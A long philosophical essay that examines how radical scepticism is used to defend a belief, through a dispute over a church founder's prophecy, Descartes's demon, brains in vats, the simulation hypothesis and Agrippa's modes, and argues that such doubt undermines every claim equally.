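# Radical scepticism as a defence of belief, and why it undermines every claim equally

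## How doubting everything is used to protect a belief

Philosophical scepticism is the view that people have no knowledge, or no good reason for their beliefs, on a wide range of subjects or on any subject. Philosophers mostly study it as a puzzle about knowledge, but people also use it to defend beliefs in arguments about religion, politics and morals. Someone whose belief is under attack may answer that nobody can know anything, so the belief is no worse supported than the critic's own.

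Suppose Ruth belongs to a church that teaches that its founder wrote down the course of a war a century before it happened. Her friend Thomas tells her that the oldest copy of the prophecy dates from after the war and uses a place name that nobody used before the peace treaty. Ruth suggests that a scribe modernised the name. Thomas then shows her a letter in which the founder's secretary describes him composing the text after the fighting was over. Ruth has no answer to the letter, and after a while she says that nobody can really know anything. She argues that Thomas cannot even prove he is not dreaming, and that he takes his historians on trust just as she takes her founder, so she will go on believing what she has always believed.

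Her reply sounds like a single thought, but it contains three claims:

1. Thomas does not know that the creed is false, because nobody knows anything.
2. His position and hers are therefore equally unjustified.
3. She may therefore go on believing the creed.

The claim that nobody knows anything doesn't imply that all positions are equally unjustified, and even together those two claims don't imply that Ruth is entitled to her belief. An atheist who had no answer to an argument for God could defend atheism in the same way.

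### The terms of the reply

Knowledge takes more than a true belief. Comesaña and Klein (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism*, give the example of someone who believes that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. She may be right, but she does not know it, because she has no justification for believing it. Justification makes a belief reasonable to hold, even if the belief is false. A traveller who reads on the station board that the train leaves at 9.40 is justified in believing it even if the board is faulty. Justification comes in degrees, from mere plausibility to certainty. The traveller has a good deal of justification but is not certain, because station boards are sometimes wrong.

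Someone who has considered a claim can believe it, disbelieve it, or suspend judgement, which means doing neither. Suspending judgement differs from never having thought about the claim, and, like belief, it can be reasonable or unreasonable. It is reasonable to suspend judgement about whether the number of stars is even but, as Comesaña and Klein note, it would be unreasonable to do so about whether Paris is the capital of France.

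Scepticism can also be local or global. A local sceptic doubts claims within one subject, so a person may hold that nobody can know what is morally right and still trust the railway timetable. A global sceptic doubts everything, or everything beyond their own mind. Comesaña and Klein sort sceptics by how much they doubt, using historical names loosely. Their "Humean" sceptic accepts that we know what we perceive and what strictly follows from it, but not what we infer in looser ways, such as that the sun will come out tomorrow. The "Cartesian" sceptic denies that we know we have hands, and accepts only that we know how things seem to us. The "Pyrrhonian" sceptic denies that we know even this. Ruth's words express the Pyrrhonian view, but her remark about dreaming supports at most the Cartesian one, since a dreamer can still know how things seem.

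An argument has symmetry when it applies with equal force to a belief and its rivals. For example, Stephen Law argues in an *Editorial* on what he calls "going nuclear" that if nothing justifies any belief, believing the Earth is flat is as reasonable as believing it is round.

Fideism is the view that religious belief rests on faith, and neither has nor needs support from reason. A fideist who hears that the proofs of God's existence fail may agree, and add that she never believed because of them. Amesbury (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism*, says the word is mostly used as a term of abuse and few people apply it to themselves. He also separates fideists from sceptics, because fideists think people can reach the truth by faith. Some writers have nevertheless combined the two positions, and Penelhum (1983), in *God and Skepticism*, calls them sceptical fideists.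 They hold that reason gives us no truth or assurance, inside religion or outside it, and they think this strengthens the case for faith. Ruth's position is close to theirs, if she means what she says.

### What each claim needs

The fact that Thomas could be mistaken does not show that he lacks knowledge. People commonly say they know train times, even though they can be wrong about them. To get from "you might be wrong" to "you do not know", Ruth has to assume that knowledge requires certainty, and Thomas can reject that assumption. He can also accept it and reply that in that case he never claimed to know, only to have much the better evidence. More careful sceptical arguments, such as those about a deceiving demon or a brain in a vat, do not have this weakness. Comesaña and Klein point out that the principle behind them does not depend on a strict standard of justification. These arguments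 make a serious case that nobody knows anything about the world, but Ruth has only hinted at it.

Even if Ruth makes her case properly, it does not follow that her position and Thomas's are equally unjustified. A doctor may not know which of two illnesses a patient has, yet have excellent reason to think one far likelier. Comesaña and Klein do link knowledge to justification: if a person has good reason to think that she does not know something, then plausibly she is not justified in believing it and should suspend judgement. This lets Ruth say that neither she nor Thomas has enough justification for belief, but one of them could still have more than the other. To show that the positions are equally unjustified, she needs the much stronger claim that neither side has any justification at all.

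*Radical Skepticism vs. Anything Goes* (2007), a blog post on the slogan that atheism is a faith position too, rejects the claim that all assumptions are equal. It concedes that everybody makes assumptions but argues that some are more reasonable than others. Anyone who wants to make sense of the world has to assume that science and reasoning are broadly on the right track, but this does not justify adding arbitrary assumptions. A reader objected in the comments that ranking assumptions requires a criterion, which is itself an assumption, so the ranking is circular. The objection has some force against a person who claims to rank assumptions from a neutral position. But it does not help Ruth much, because calling all assumptions equal is also a way of ranking them, and she would need a criterion for that too.

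Even if Ruth is right that there is no reason to believe the creed and none to deny it, it doesn't follow that she may believe it. Nobody has any reason to think the number of stars is even rather than odd, and nobody concludes that he may therefore believe it is even. The natural conclusion is that Ruth and Thomas should both suspend judgement. Comesaña and Klein define scepticism about a subject as the claim that suspending judgement is the only justified attitude to it. On that definition, a consistent sceptic would tell Ruth to give up her belief in the creed and Thomas to give up his disbelief. *Radical Skepticism vs. Anything Goes* agrees that we should not believe something when we have no good reason to, and describes a reply like Ruth's as "not so much an argument as a negotiation", in which each party promises to overlook the other's lack of reasons.

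Some philosophers do defend a right to believe where the evidence does not settle the matter, and each of them adds something to the bare lack of proof:

- William James, as an earlier version of the *Fideism* entry explains, allowed it only when the intellect cannot decide and the choice is live (each option is a real possibility for the person), forced (there is no third option) and momentous.
- John Bishop, in Amesbury's account, asks for evidence that fits belief and unbelief equally well, and also for motives and a content of faith that pass a moral test.
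- Jackson, in *Permissivism about Religious Belief*, argues that rational people may differ about God partly because there is powerful evidence on both sides.
- Tilley (1989), in *The Prudence of Religious Commitment*, argues that Christian faith and secular humanism are level as far as reasons for their truth go, and then turns to prudence to break the stalemate.

All four require reliable reasoning, because someone has to examine the evidence and find that it doesn't settle the question. Ruth turned to doubting everything when the evidence seemed to be settling it.

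### Answering an objection and earning a belief

Believers use doubt for two purposes, and much of the confusion about Ruth's reply comes from not separating them. In the defensive use, they answer an objection by arguing that it depends on something nobody is in a position to know. In the permissive use, they go further and conclude that they may hold the belief. The first does not establish the second, just as a defence lawyer can answer the prosecution by showing that the only witness stood too far away to see a face, without showing where her client was that night.

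Sceptical theism is an example of doubt used only to defend a belief. Sceptical theists believe in God and hold that we cannot judge what reasons God would have for permitting evil. They are answering roughly this argument: a fawn dies slowly in a forest fire; we can think of nothing that would justify a good God in allowing this; so probably nothing would; so probably there is no such God. Sceptical theists reject the step from "we can think of nothing" to "probably nothing would" because the goods we know of may be a poor sample of the goods there are. This doubt only undermines certain arguments for atheism, and Michael Bergmann, who defends sceptical theism, acknowledges that the doubt "does nothing to show that theism is likely to be true" (quoted in Machuca 2024, *Skeptical Theism, Fideism, and Pyrrhonian Skepticism*).

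Bergmann can stop there because he intends his doubt to be local. Ruth could have done something similar by questioning only the letter (its date, the handwriting, whether the secretary bore a grudge). That would have weakened Thomas's case and kept her own reasons for the creed, such as the founder's reputation for honesty or her experience in prayer. Instead she doubted everything, so she can no longer rely on those reasons any more than Thomas can rely on the letter.

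Holyer (1989), in *Scepticism, Evidentialism and the Parity Argument*, argues that sceptical arguments can do more than defend religious belief. He reports the common opinion that they may disarm objections but only put believer and objector on a level, adding nothing to the justification of the belief. He responds that sceptical arguments have led some philosophers to revise their standards of justification and fit them to context, without giving up on justified belief. He follows Pascal, who used scepticism within an argument for Christianity from evidence. Holyer may well be right, but his view does not help Ruth. It holds that some beliefs are still justified after the sceptic's arguments, so the creed would have to meet the revised standards, and the secretary's letter would still have to be considered.

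Scepticism has long been used to permit belief. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, Catholic writers used newly rediscovered Greek and Roman sceptical arguments against the Reformation. Amesbury, following the historian Richard Popkin, summarises their case as the claim that scepticism undermines any reason for becoming a Protestant, so one should remain a Catholic on the basis of faith alone. This may succeed as a defence against Protestant arguments, but it misses the point as a reason for remaining a Catholic, as Amesbury remarks, because the same scepticism undermines any reason for staying.

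### Why the reply attracts thoughtful people

Law suspects that the reply is usually a ploy. He may be right about most speakers, but clearly sincere and able people have also had reasons for being drawn to it.

One is that sceptical arguments are hard to refute. In everyday speech a sceptic is a stubborn person who denies, say, that anyone landed on the Moon. Echeverri (2025), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Skepticism*, contrasts this with the philosophers' meaning, in which scepticism is the conclusion of a paradoxical argument, roughly one whose steps all look acceptable although its conclusion does not. Calling the conclusion absurd is no answer to such an argument. One has to find the faulty step, and philosophers who are sure that there is one disagree about which it is. The quick retort, that anyone who says "nobody knows anything" claims to know at least that, does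 less damage than people expect. Comesaña and Klein observe that a thorough sceptic can suspend judgement about scepticism too, without contradicting herself. (Ruth would pay for this way out, since she could then hardly use scepticism as a premise against Thomas.)

Doubt can also come from humility. The Greek word for a sceptic meant an inquirer. Echeverri explains that the ancient sceptics examined opinions until they realised that they lacked good reasons to believe them, then suspended judgement and found that this freed them from distress. Christians had their own grounds for distrusting the intellect. The Protestant reformers held that the Fall had corrupted it, Montaigne used sceptical arguments to humble it, and Kant, as quoted by Amesbury, "found it necessary to deny knowledge, in order to make room for faith". But the Catholic Church has repeatedly condemned fideism, and in 1998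 John Paul II warned against its revival.

A believer who exempts only religion from rational assessment seems to be asking for special treatment, and a critic will say that immunity to counter-evidence is a mark of dogmatism. In *Quasi-Fideism and Sceptical Fideism*, Pritchard (2021) thinks that the sceptical fideist is better placed here, because she applies a general account of the limits of reasons instead of making an exception for religion. That seems a real advantage, but accepting these limits does not obviously lead to faith. Machuca starts from the same human limits and recommends suspending judgement, because people with conflicting creeds also appeal to faith, and any of them, oneself included, may be believing what they wish were true.

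The next parts cover the two main arguments for general doubt, one from demons and brains in vats and the other from reason's inability to justify itself, followed by tests of whether such doubt protects rival beliefs just as well and how it affects the odds between them. Later parts cover the grounds believers offer for bringing the belief back, the claim that belief in God escapes the doubt, the difference between a fair demand for equal standards and a retreat into doubt, and the signs that speakers doubt only when it suits them.

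## Setting out the argument from demons and brains in vats

Ruth's remark that Thomas cannot prove he is not dreaming has its best-known source in René Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). Descartes had discovered that many opinions he had held since his youth were false, and he wanted to rebuild the sciences on something he could not doubt. He made it a rule that if he found any reason to doubt an opinion, he would withhold assent from it as firmly as if it were plainly false.

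### The dream, the demon, the vat and the simulation

Descartes's senses had sometimes misled him about things that were small or far away, but it seemed insane to doubt that he was sitting by the fire in a winter dressing gown, holding a sheet of paper. Then he remembered that he had often dreamt of such scenes while undressed in bed, and he could find no sure way to tell waking from sleep. This casts doubt on physics, astronomy and medicine, because the things they study may exist only in the dream, but not on arithmetic, since two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep.

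Descartes needed a deceiver to extend the doubt to arithmetic. An all-powerful God, he reasoned, could have arranged that there is no earth or sky, and that he goes wrong every time he adds two and three. Some readers would sooner deny that such a God exists than doubt everything, and he told them that this would not help: the weaker the cause that produced them, the likelier it is that they are imperfect enough to be always wrong. Finally he put a "malignant demon" in God's place, a being of great power and cunning who uses the sky, colours and sounds as traps for his belief. He never claimed that there was such a demon. His old opinions kept returning out of habit, and he pretended for a time that they were false in order to counterbalance them. (His way out of the doubt relied on God, and a later part examines it.)

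Twentieth-century philosophers replaced the demon with a computer. In the usual version, which Smith describes in *Underdetermination and Closure*, I am a disembodied brain floating in a vat of nutrients, and a supercomputer monitors my brain's output and feeds it signals that produce the experiences I am having now. Smith notes that the story's only essential features are that it fits my experiences and contradicts many of my ordinary beliefs.

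Comesaña and Klein, in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, give two conditions for a sceptical scenario. If it were true, I would not know the thing in question, and I would be unable to tell the scenario apart from a situation in which I did know it. My belief could still be true in such a scenario. For example, a demon could make a bodiless mind believe that there are hands in front of it while dangling real, unattached hands there, which would make the belief true only by luck.

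The current form of the idea is the simulation hypothesis, according to which we live in a computer simulation. In *Précis of Reality+*, the philosopher David Chalmers restates Descartes's argument with a simulation in place of the demon. In some versions of the hypothesis, a biological brain receives its input from a computer, much as in the vat, while in others the brain is itself part of the program.

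The demon only has to be possible, and nobody has offered evidence that it exists, but some philosophers do offer reasons for thinking that we are in a simulation. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) argued that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. He reasoned that simulated people would vastly outnumber the originals, so anyone who cannot tell which she is should think she is probably simulated. Chalmers makes the argument more general, saying that we are probably simulated unless there are "sim blockers", meaning anything that would keep simulated humanlike beings from outnumbering the rest. For example, simulations might be unable to be conscious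 or need too much computing power, or their makers might choose not to create them.

Philosophers dispute how seriously to take this. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies to Peter Godfrey-Smith, who suspects that conscious experience depends on biological processes that a program could represent but not have. Chalmers asks him to give just a 10% chance to conscious humanlike simulations being possible, and a 10% chance to people making many of them. If the two are independent, there is a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated, which Chalmers thinks is more than enough to take seriously. Godfrey-Smith (2025) answers him point by point in *Simulation Scenarios*.

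Physicists and astronomers have also considered whether we live in a simulation. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect the technology of other civilisations, lists traces that a simulation might leave, such as rounding errors in the laws of physics. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that the universe cannot be a simulation, because a complete physics contains truths that no algorithm can produce. Neither approach removes Descartes's doubt. A search for traces can only detect a simulation that leaves them. Even if no computer could reproduce the whole universe, one could still be feeding convincing experiences to a single person, and anyone who follows the proof learned the physics through experiences that might have been produced in this way.

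### Two arguments from the same scenario

People who appeal to these scenarios often run two arguments together. Smith sets them out separately, and with hands as the example they go as follows. This is the closure argument:

1. If I know that I have hands, I can know that I am not a (handless) brain in a vat.
2. I cannot know that I am not a brain in a vat.
3. So I do not know that I have hands.

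And this is the underdetermination argument:

1. If I know that I have hands, I have reasons that favour my having hands over my being a brain in a vat.
2. I have no such reasons, because my experience would be the same either way.
3. So I do not know that I have hands.

Closure is the principle that people can extend their knowledge by deduction. Smith says many philosophers have settled on a version in which someone who knows P, knows that P entails Q, and competently deduces Q from P while still knowing P comes to know Q. For example, someone who knows that Anne has two brothers can deduce, and so come to know, that Anne has at least one. Similarly, someone who knows that she has hands should be able to deduce, and so come to know, that she is not a handless brain.

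Comesaña and Klein also state closure for justification and allow for degrees. If *p* entails *q*, and a person has justification of degree *u* for *p*, then she has justification of degree *v* for *q*, where *u* ≤ *v*. A claim therefore never has more justification than anything it entails. So if I have no justification for thinking that I am not a brain in a vat, I have none for thinking that I have hands.

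The closure argument, as Smith states it, is only against knowledge. Even if I don't know that I have hands, I could still have much better reasons to believe that I do than to believe that I am a brain in a vat. The underdetermination argument is against those reasons too, since on this argument my evidence does not support the first belief over the second. Ruth wants to say that her position and Thomas's are equally well supported, so she would need the underdetermination argument.

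The key premise is that my experience gives me no more reason to believe that I have hands than that I am a brain in a vat. The usual argument for it is that I would have the same experience in both cases. Smith points out that this supports the premise only if we also accept a general rule that when two incompatible claims both fit my experience, my evidence never favours one over the other. The rule has clear counterexamples. Suppose I throw a fair die and it lands out of sight. "It landed on a number from one to five" and "it landed on six" both fit my experience, but I clearly have more reason to believe the first. Or suppose someone I have no reason to distrust tells me that it is raining. She could have said the same thing if she were lying, but her statement still gives me more reason to believe that it is raining than that she is lying.

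Smith also shows that anyone who accepts the rule is already a sceptic and doesn't need the argument. Under the rule, my reasons can favour a claim over all its rivals only if every rival contradicts my experience, which means that my experience guarantees the claim. But my experience guarantees nothing about hands, other people or the past, so the rule doesn't allow this sort of support for any claim about them.

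A sceptic gains little by narrowing the rule to say that evidence never favours a claim over a rival that entails the evidence, because anybody can turn a rival that merely fits the evidence into one that entails it. We can make the vat story entail my experience by adding that the brain seems to see a desk, a screen and so on. We can likewise turn "the die landed on six" into "the die landed on six, and I seem to have just thrown a die that rolled out of sight". The addition does not make a six as likely as a number from one to five.

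Smith concludes that the underdetermination argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. He takes the closure argument more seriously. Its defender can say that nobody can know a hypothesis is false if it entails everything she experiences. That rule doesn't directly stop me from knowing that I have hands, because "I have no hands" does not entail my experience, so the sceptic also needs closure. We can therefore avoid scepticism by giving up either the rule or closure. Smith seems right that a non-sceptic is under no pressure to accept the rule, but this doesn't tell us what reason we have for thinking that we are not brains in vats.

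### From possible error to equal support

Most people who use these scenarios in conversation do not state either argument. They slide through three statements:

1. I could be mistaken about this.
2. I do not know it.
3. No belief about it is better supported than any other.

Neither step is valid as it stands, because in each case the earlier statement could be true and the later one false.

The step from "I could be mistaken" to "I do not know" again assumes that knowledge requires certainty, a view philosophers call infallibilism. Smith observes that this assumption leads to scepticism by itself. If people know only what their experience guarantees, they know only how things seem to them, and the argument does not need the vat or the closure principle. Ruth could instead use the closure argument, but she would then have to defend both closure and the claim that nobody can know they are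 not a brain in a vat.

Getting from "I do not know" to "no belief is better supported" is harder, and Descartes refuses to take that step. In the First Meditation, after finding that he can doubt all his former opinions, he still calls them "highly probable" and says it is much more reasonable to believe them than to deny them, so he ranks some beliefs above others. He withholds assent only because he wants certainty, and he adds that doing so is safe because his present aim is knowledge, not action.

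The underdetermination argument does not show that rival claims are equally supported either, because it compares an ordinary belief only with the vat story. Ruth and Thomas disagree about whether the founder wrote before or after the war, and neither of them is telling a vat story. Even if neither claim has more support than the vat story, one may still have more support than the other, just as two runners can differ in speed though neither is faster than a third. A sceptic could insist that both claims have *exactly* as much support as the vat story, and therefore as much as each other. But the same must then apply to the die. If there is only a vat, there is no die, so "one to five" and "six" would each have exactly as much support as the vat story, and therefore as much as each other, which is very hard to believe.

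One valid argument for equality starts with a scenario in which there was never any founder, war or letter, and adds the premise that nobody has even the slightest justification for thinking that she is not in it. By the graded version of closure, nobody then has the slightest justification for any claim that entails that the founder existed, so all such claims are equally unjustified. Comesaña and Klein say that the sceptic does mean that we lack justification for rejecting the scenario even by the most relaxed standard. If Ruth can establish that premise, she can have her conclusion, but then the creed's account of its founder and her suggestion about the scribe have no justification either. The obvious grounds for the premise are also the rules about experience that Smith rejects.

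### How philosophers answer, and whether the answers help disputed beliefs

Few philosophers accept the sceptical conclusion. In the latest large survey of the profession, *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 5.4% of the 1,764 who took a position on the external world accepted or leaned towards scepticism. Another 6.6% favoured idealism (roughly, the view that reality is mental), and 79.5% favoured non-sceptical realism, the view that there is an external world and we know about it.

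They agree much less about what is wrong with the sceptic's argument. PhilPapers' *Response to external-world skepticism* gives the replies that 931 of them considered strongest. Pragmatic replies were the most popular, at 22.8%, followed by inference to the best explanation at 22.1% and externalism about knowledge at 18.9%. Dogmatism, the view that an experience justifies the matching belief unless there is some reason to doubt it, received 13.4%, contextualism 10.7%, and arguments from meaning like Putnam's 8.4%. A sceptic may fairly say that an argument deserves some respect if most philosophers reject its conclusion but cannot agree on its flaw.

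Pragmatic replies hold, roughly, that we have good practical reasons to set scepticism aside. Crispin Wright's view is similar. As Comesaña and Klein explain it, we are entitled to accept without evidence that we are not in a sceptical scenario, because otherwise we would not be justified in believing anything. One may object that needing an assumption does not make it true. Even if we have this entitlement, it extends only to what all inquiry needs. It does not cover Ruth's creed, because historians can work without it.

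The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore held up a hand and said that here was one hand. His reply keeps the closure principle but turns the sceptic's argument round: I know that I have hands; if I know that, I can know that I am not a handless brain in a vat; so I can know that I am not one. Logic alone cannot settle the dispute, since Moore and the sceptic both accept the conditional premise and each rejects the other's remaining premise. Moore's supporters say that we are far more certain that we have hands than we are of any philosopher's premise.

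The main objection is that we may need some justification for rejecting the vat hypothesis before we can rely on our belief that we have hands, in which case that belief cannot supply the justification. Comesaña and Klein find it plausible that we do need it first, and they discuss an example by Fred Dretske. A father at the zoo tells his son that the animals in the pen marked "Zebras" are zebras. If they are zebras, they are not mules that the zoo has cleverly painted. But if the boy worries that they are painted mules, his father cannot reassure him by pointing at the stripes, because painted mules would have stripes too.

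Ruth could copy Moore by saying that she knows the creed is true and that it implies the secretary's letter is mistaken, so the letter is mistaken. Thomas can use the same reasoning to argue from the letter that the creed is mistaken. Moore's argument is persuasive because nearly everyone, including most people who puzzle over scepticism, is surer that they have hands than that the sceptic's premises are true. The creed has no such advantage over the letter, at least for anyone not already sure of it.

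Fallibilists hold that people can know things on evidence that does not guarantee them, as the traveller who relies on the station board does. This removes infallibilism from the slide, and it lets us say that we have evidence against being brains in vats, even though it does not rule that out. Critics ask what that evidence is. Duncan Pritchard, whose argument Smith examines, accepts that inconclusive evidence can often favour one claim over another, but denies that it can do so here. If we point out that nobody has the technology to keep a brain alive in a vat, a brain in a vat would think it had the same reason to believe it was not one. Smith answers that Pritchard is again assuming that evidence cannot favour one possibility over another if we would have that evidence in either case.

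Fallibilism can extend to disputed beliefs on the same terms as any others. Ruth may know the creed is true without being able to prove it, if the evidence is good enough. But she can no longer dismiss the letter by saying it *might* be a forgery, and needs some reason to think it is one.

**Inference to the best explanation** is the reply that the ordinary world explains our experience better than the vat does. My desk looks the same each morning because it is a solid thing that stays put, whereas the vat story needs a computer and a program that happens to imitate a desk. If this is right, the premise that experience favours neither is false. One objection is that nothing guarantees that simpler explanations are likelier to be true. Another comes from the simulation argument. SelfAwarePatterns' *Can we know if we’re in a simulation?* (2022), a post on a personal blog, argues that an unsimulated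 universe is simpler than the same universe inside another one, and likens this to an argument of Bertrand Russell's. It also reports Chalmers's objection that the argument is weaker if we have reason to believe that there are many perfect simulations.

This answer can help a disputed belief if the belief explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Ruth's belief explains it poorly. If the founder composed the prophecy after the war, that alone would explain both the new place name and the secretary's letter. Ruth needs a scribe to account for the name and something else to account for the letter.

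**Contextualism.** Contextualists compare "justified" with "tall". A boy may be tall for a ten-year-old but short for a basketball player. Likewise, the standard for being justified, or for knowing, is low in everyday settings such as a railway station and very high in a philosophy seminar. The sceptic who says "nobody knows that they have hands" says something true in the seminar, but this does not contradict what people say at the station. Comesaña and Klein object that the sceptic denies us even the smallest amount of justification, so lowering the standard does not help unless someone shows separately that we have some. That may be why contextualism does much better as a theory of knowledge claims, which 54.6% favoured in the PhilPapers survey, than as an answer to the sceptic.

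Changing the standard for "tall" changes who counts as tall, but not who is taller. If Ruth raises the standard until Thomas's letter fails to justify anything, her grounds for the creed fail as well, and if she lowers it to readmit them, she has to readmit the letter too. A related theory ties the standard to what is at stake for the person. A faint memory of juice in the fridge is good enough for someone who is thirsty, but not for a diabetic who urgently needs sugar. On that theory, a believer who has built her life around a creed would need more justification for it than a casual inquirer.

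Externalists hold that knowledge depends partly on facts that the knower may be unable to check, such as whether her belief comes from a reliable source. If my eyes work properly, I know that I have hands, whether or not I can prove it to a sceptic. In Robert Nozick's version, knowledge is true belief that tracks the truth: I would believe the thing if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. I therefore know that I have hands, because I would notice if I lost them, but I do not know that I am not in a vat, because in a vat I would still believe that I was not. Nozick therefore gives up closure, the principle that if I know one thing and know that it entails another, I also know the other.

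His last condition seems too strict. Comesaña and Klein retell a case in which someone leaves iced lemonade in the hot sun, goes indoors for half an hour and concludes that it is no longer cold. She surely knows this, although she would believe the same if some freak event had kept it cold. Ernest Sosa proposed a different test, that the person could not easily have held the belief on that basis and been wrong. By this test we can know that we are not in vats, as long as being in one is a remote possibility. Sosa's test also has counterexamples. In one, a guest is correctly told that a party is down the left-hand road. The host had secretly planned to give Michael the same directions and then move the party, and the guest had nearly come disguised as Michael. The guest seems to know where the party is, although he could easily have been wrong.

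Timothy Williamson holds that our evidence consists of what we know, so a person who sees her hands has evidence that the brain in a vat lacks. Chalmers replies in *The Simulation Hypothesis* that whether I have that evidence is part of what we are trying to find out. The same objection applies to externalism generally. Externalism implies that we have knowledge if the world is roughly as we think, but the sceptic was asking whether the world is that way.

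Externalism could do more for a disputed belief than any of the other answers. If Ruth came to her creed through a reliable process, she may know that it is true without evidence to show Thomas. But members of a rival church can say the same of their creed, and no one can tell from externalism alone which process is reliable.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that "I am a brain in a vat" cannot be true when I say it. He held that a word refers to a thing only if the speaker has a suitable causal connection with it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* notes that even some opponents of externalism about meaning, such as John Searle, seem to accept this requirement. A brain that has always been in a vat lacks the causal connection we have with vats, so its word "vat" refers at most to something in the computer's signals. When it says "I am a brain in a vat", it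 makes a false claim about those signals. If I am not in a vat, the sentence is also false when I say it.

Skinner (2018), in *I may be a Brain in a Vat*, replies that the sentence is false in both cases, and I still cannot tell which case I am in. Skinner calls the argument invalid, which may go too far, since Putnam seems to show that I can truly say "I am not a brain in a vat", but the brain in the vat can truly say it too. The argument also covers only some scenarios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* credits Putnam with an apparent refutation of "a version" of the vat hypothesis. If a scientist put my brain in a vat last night, my words would still have their old meanings, and I could truly say that I was in one. In Ruth's case, nobody doubts that "the founder wrote before the war" is meaningful, but a meaningful sentence can be false.

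**Chalmers's realism about simulations.** Chalmers grants that we cannot know we are not in a simulation, but denies that this leaves us ignorant of the world around us. He argues in *Précis of Reality+* that photons are whatever plays the role of photons in physics. If we are in a simulation, digital entities play that role, so photons are digital entities, and they exist. The same goes for hands and tables. Most ordinary beliefs depend on the world's causal structure, which a good simulation preserves. If he is right, having hands does not entail being outside a simulation, so the closure argument lacks the entailment it needs.

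Many people find this hard to accept. Chalmers reports that Terence Horgan thinks it intuitively clear that a brain in a vat has mostly false beliefs, especially about space. Chalmers answers that physics has already overturned our naive picture of space without showing that nobody is six feet tall. Eric Schwitzgebel raises a different worry, that the simulation might contain only one city, so that anyone who remembers growing up elsewhere has false memories of childhood. Chalmers thinks that if we are in a simulation, it is probably a large one. Even if there were a million tiny simulations for each large one, a large one holds billions of people, so about a thousand times as many people would live in large ones. He still allows a chance of perhaps one in ten that ours would be small.

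*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes "algorithmic idealism", a theory that departs even further from common sense. It starts from an observer's sequence of experiences and assumes no external world, but it predicts that, with some probability, the observer will come to experience what looks like one. In symbols, the difference between **P**(*y* | *x*₁…*x*ₙ) and *μ*(*y* | *x*₁…*x*ₙ) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, where **P** is the chance the theory gives to a next experience *y* after experiences *x*₁…*x*ₙ, and *μ* is the chance a simple, computable world would give it. The prediction has exceptions, including some simulated observers. Where it holds, somebody who doubted that there was any world behind her experience could still have good reason to expect one experience rather than another, such as seeing the sun rise tomorrow.

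Chalmers's answer does not change the dispute between Ruth and Thomas. If they live in a large simulation, the secretary's letter is digital, but it is as much evidence against the prophecy as a paper letter would be. But Chalmers concedes that one of Descartes's scenarios is particularly difficult to defeat. If the demon tampers with our reasoning itself, so that we add two and three incorrectly, it does not help to say that tables are digital, because we would have to use that same reasoning to conclude that we were safe.

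## Setting out the argument that reason cannot justify itself

Descartes imagined a demon to cast doubt on his own reasoning, but an older argument requires only that we ask for reasons, and then for reasons for those reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) explains that modern scepticism is about whether knowledge is possible, while ancient Pyrrhonian scepticism is about whether belief is rational. If the older argument works, neither Ruth nor Thomas has any justification at all, so Ruth can establish the equality she wants without mentioning dreams or vats.

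### Agrippa's modes

Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, sets out the argument as five "modes", which are standard ways of bringing someone to suspend judgement. He was a doctor and philosopher who probably lived in the second or third century CE, and another ancient writer credits the modes to an earlier sceptic called Agrippa. Two of them start from conflict. People disagree endlessly about almost everything, and things appear differently to different observers, as when honey tastes sweet to a healthy person and bitter to someone with jaundice. The other three come into play when somebody offers a reason to settle the matter:

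- The reason needs a further reason, which needs another, without end.
- The reason depends on the very claim it was meant to support.
- The speaker stops at something she merely assumes.

Every chain of reasons either goes on for ever or ends, and if it ends, it ends either in the claim it started from or in something that has no support.

A traveller believes that her train leaves at 9.40 because the station board shows that time. She trusts the board because it has been right every morning this month, and she knows that because she remembers catching the trains. Now she needs a reason to trust her memory. She can say that it agrees with her diary, that the diary agrees with her bank statements, that the bank keeps careful records, and so on, but each answer needs a reason of its own. She can argue in a circle, saying that her memory is reliable because it matches the diary, and that the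 diary is reliable because she remembers writing it each evening. Or she can say that memory is generally reliable and give no further reason.

Most of the philosophers Sextus opposed ended the chain of reasons at some claim they did not prove. Aristotle had considered the same three possibilities and opted for first principles that need no proof. Sextus objects that if the traveller may assume that memory is reliable, someone else may assume with equal right that it is not. And if assuming something is a good way to establish it, she could simply assume that the train leaves at 9.40, without relying on her memory. He adds that assuming something true without proof makes it suspect, but this objection is weaker, since failing to prove a claim does not make it less likely to be true.

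Finding fault with an argument is not always a reason to suspend judgement about its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who argues that the world will end tomorrow because Nostradamus said so. We can see that the argument is terrible and still be confident that the world will not end tomorrow. Jonathan Barnes, a leading interpreter of Sextus, answers that we should suspend judgement if the bad argument is all we have to go on. To justify suspending judgement, the modes must therefore defeat every reason on both sides, and Sextus claims that they apply to every subject of inquiry.

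### The problem of the criterion

To settle a dispute, people need a standard for telling true claims from false ones, which ancient philosophers called a criterion. But they also dispute which standard to use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Renaissance Skepticism* describes the problem of the criterion as how to justify a standard of truth, and settle disputes over it, without arguing in a circle.

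Suppose Thomas holds that documents from the time outweigh later tradition, and Ruth holds that her church's tradition outweighs documents. Thomas may say that his standard has given the right answers in other cases. But he must have had some way of telling that those answers were right. If he used the same standard, he is arguing in a circle, and if he used another, he has to defend that one. Ruth has the same difficulty with hers. (Catholics and Protestants had a dispute of this form during the Reformation.)

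Sextus raises a similar problem about the senses. Someone who has never met Socrates cannot tell from a portrait whether it looks like him, and a mind that has only its own impressions likewise cannot tell whether they resemble anything outside it.

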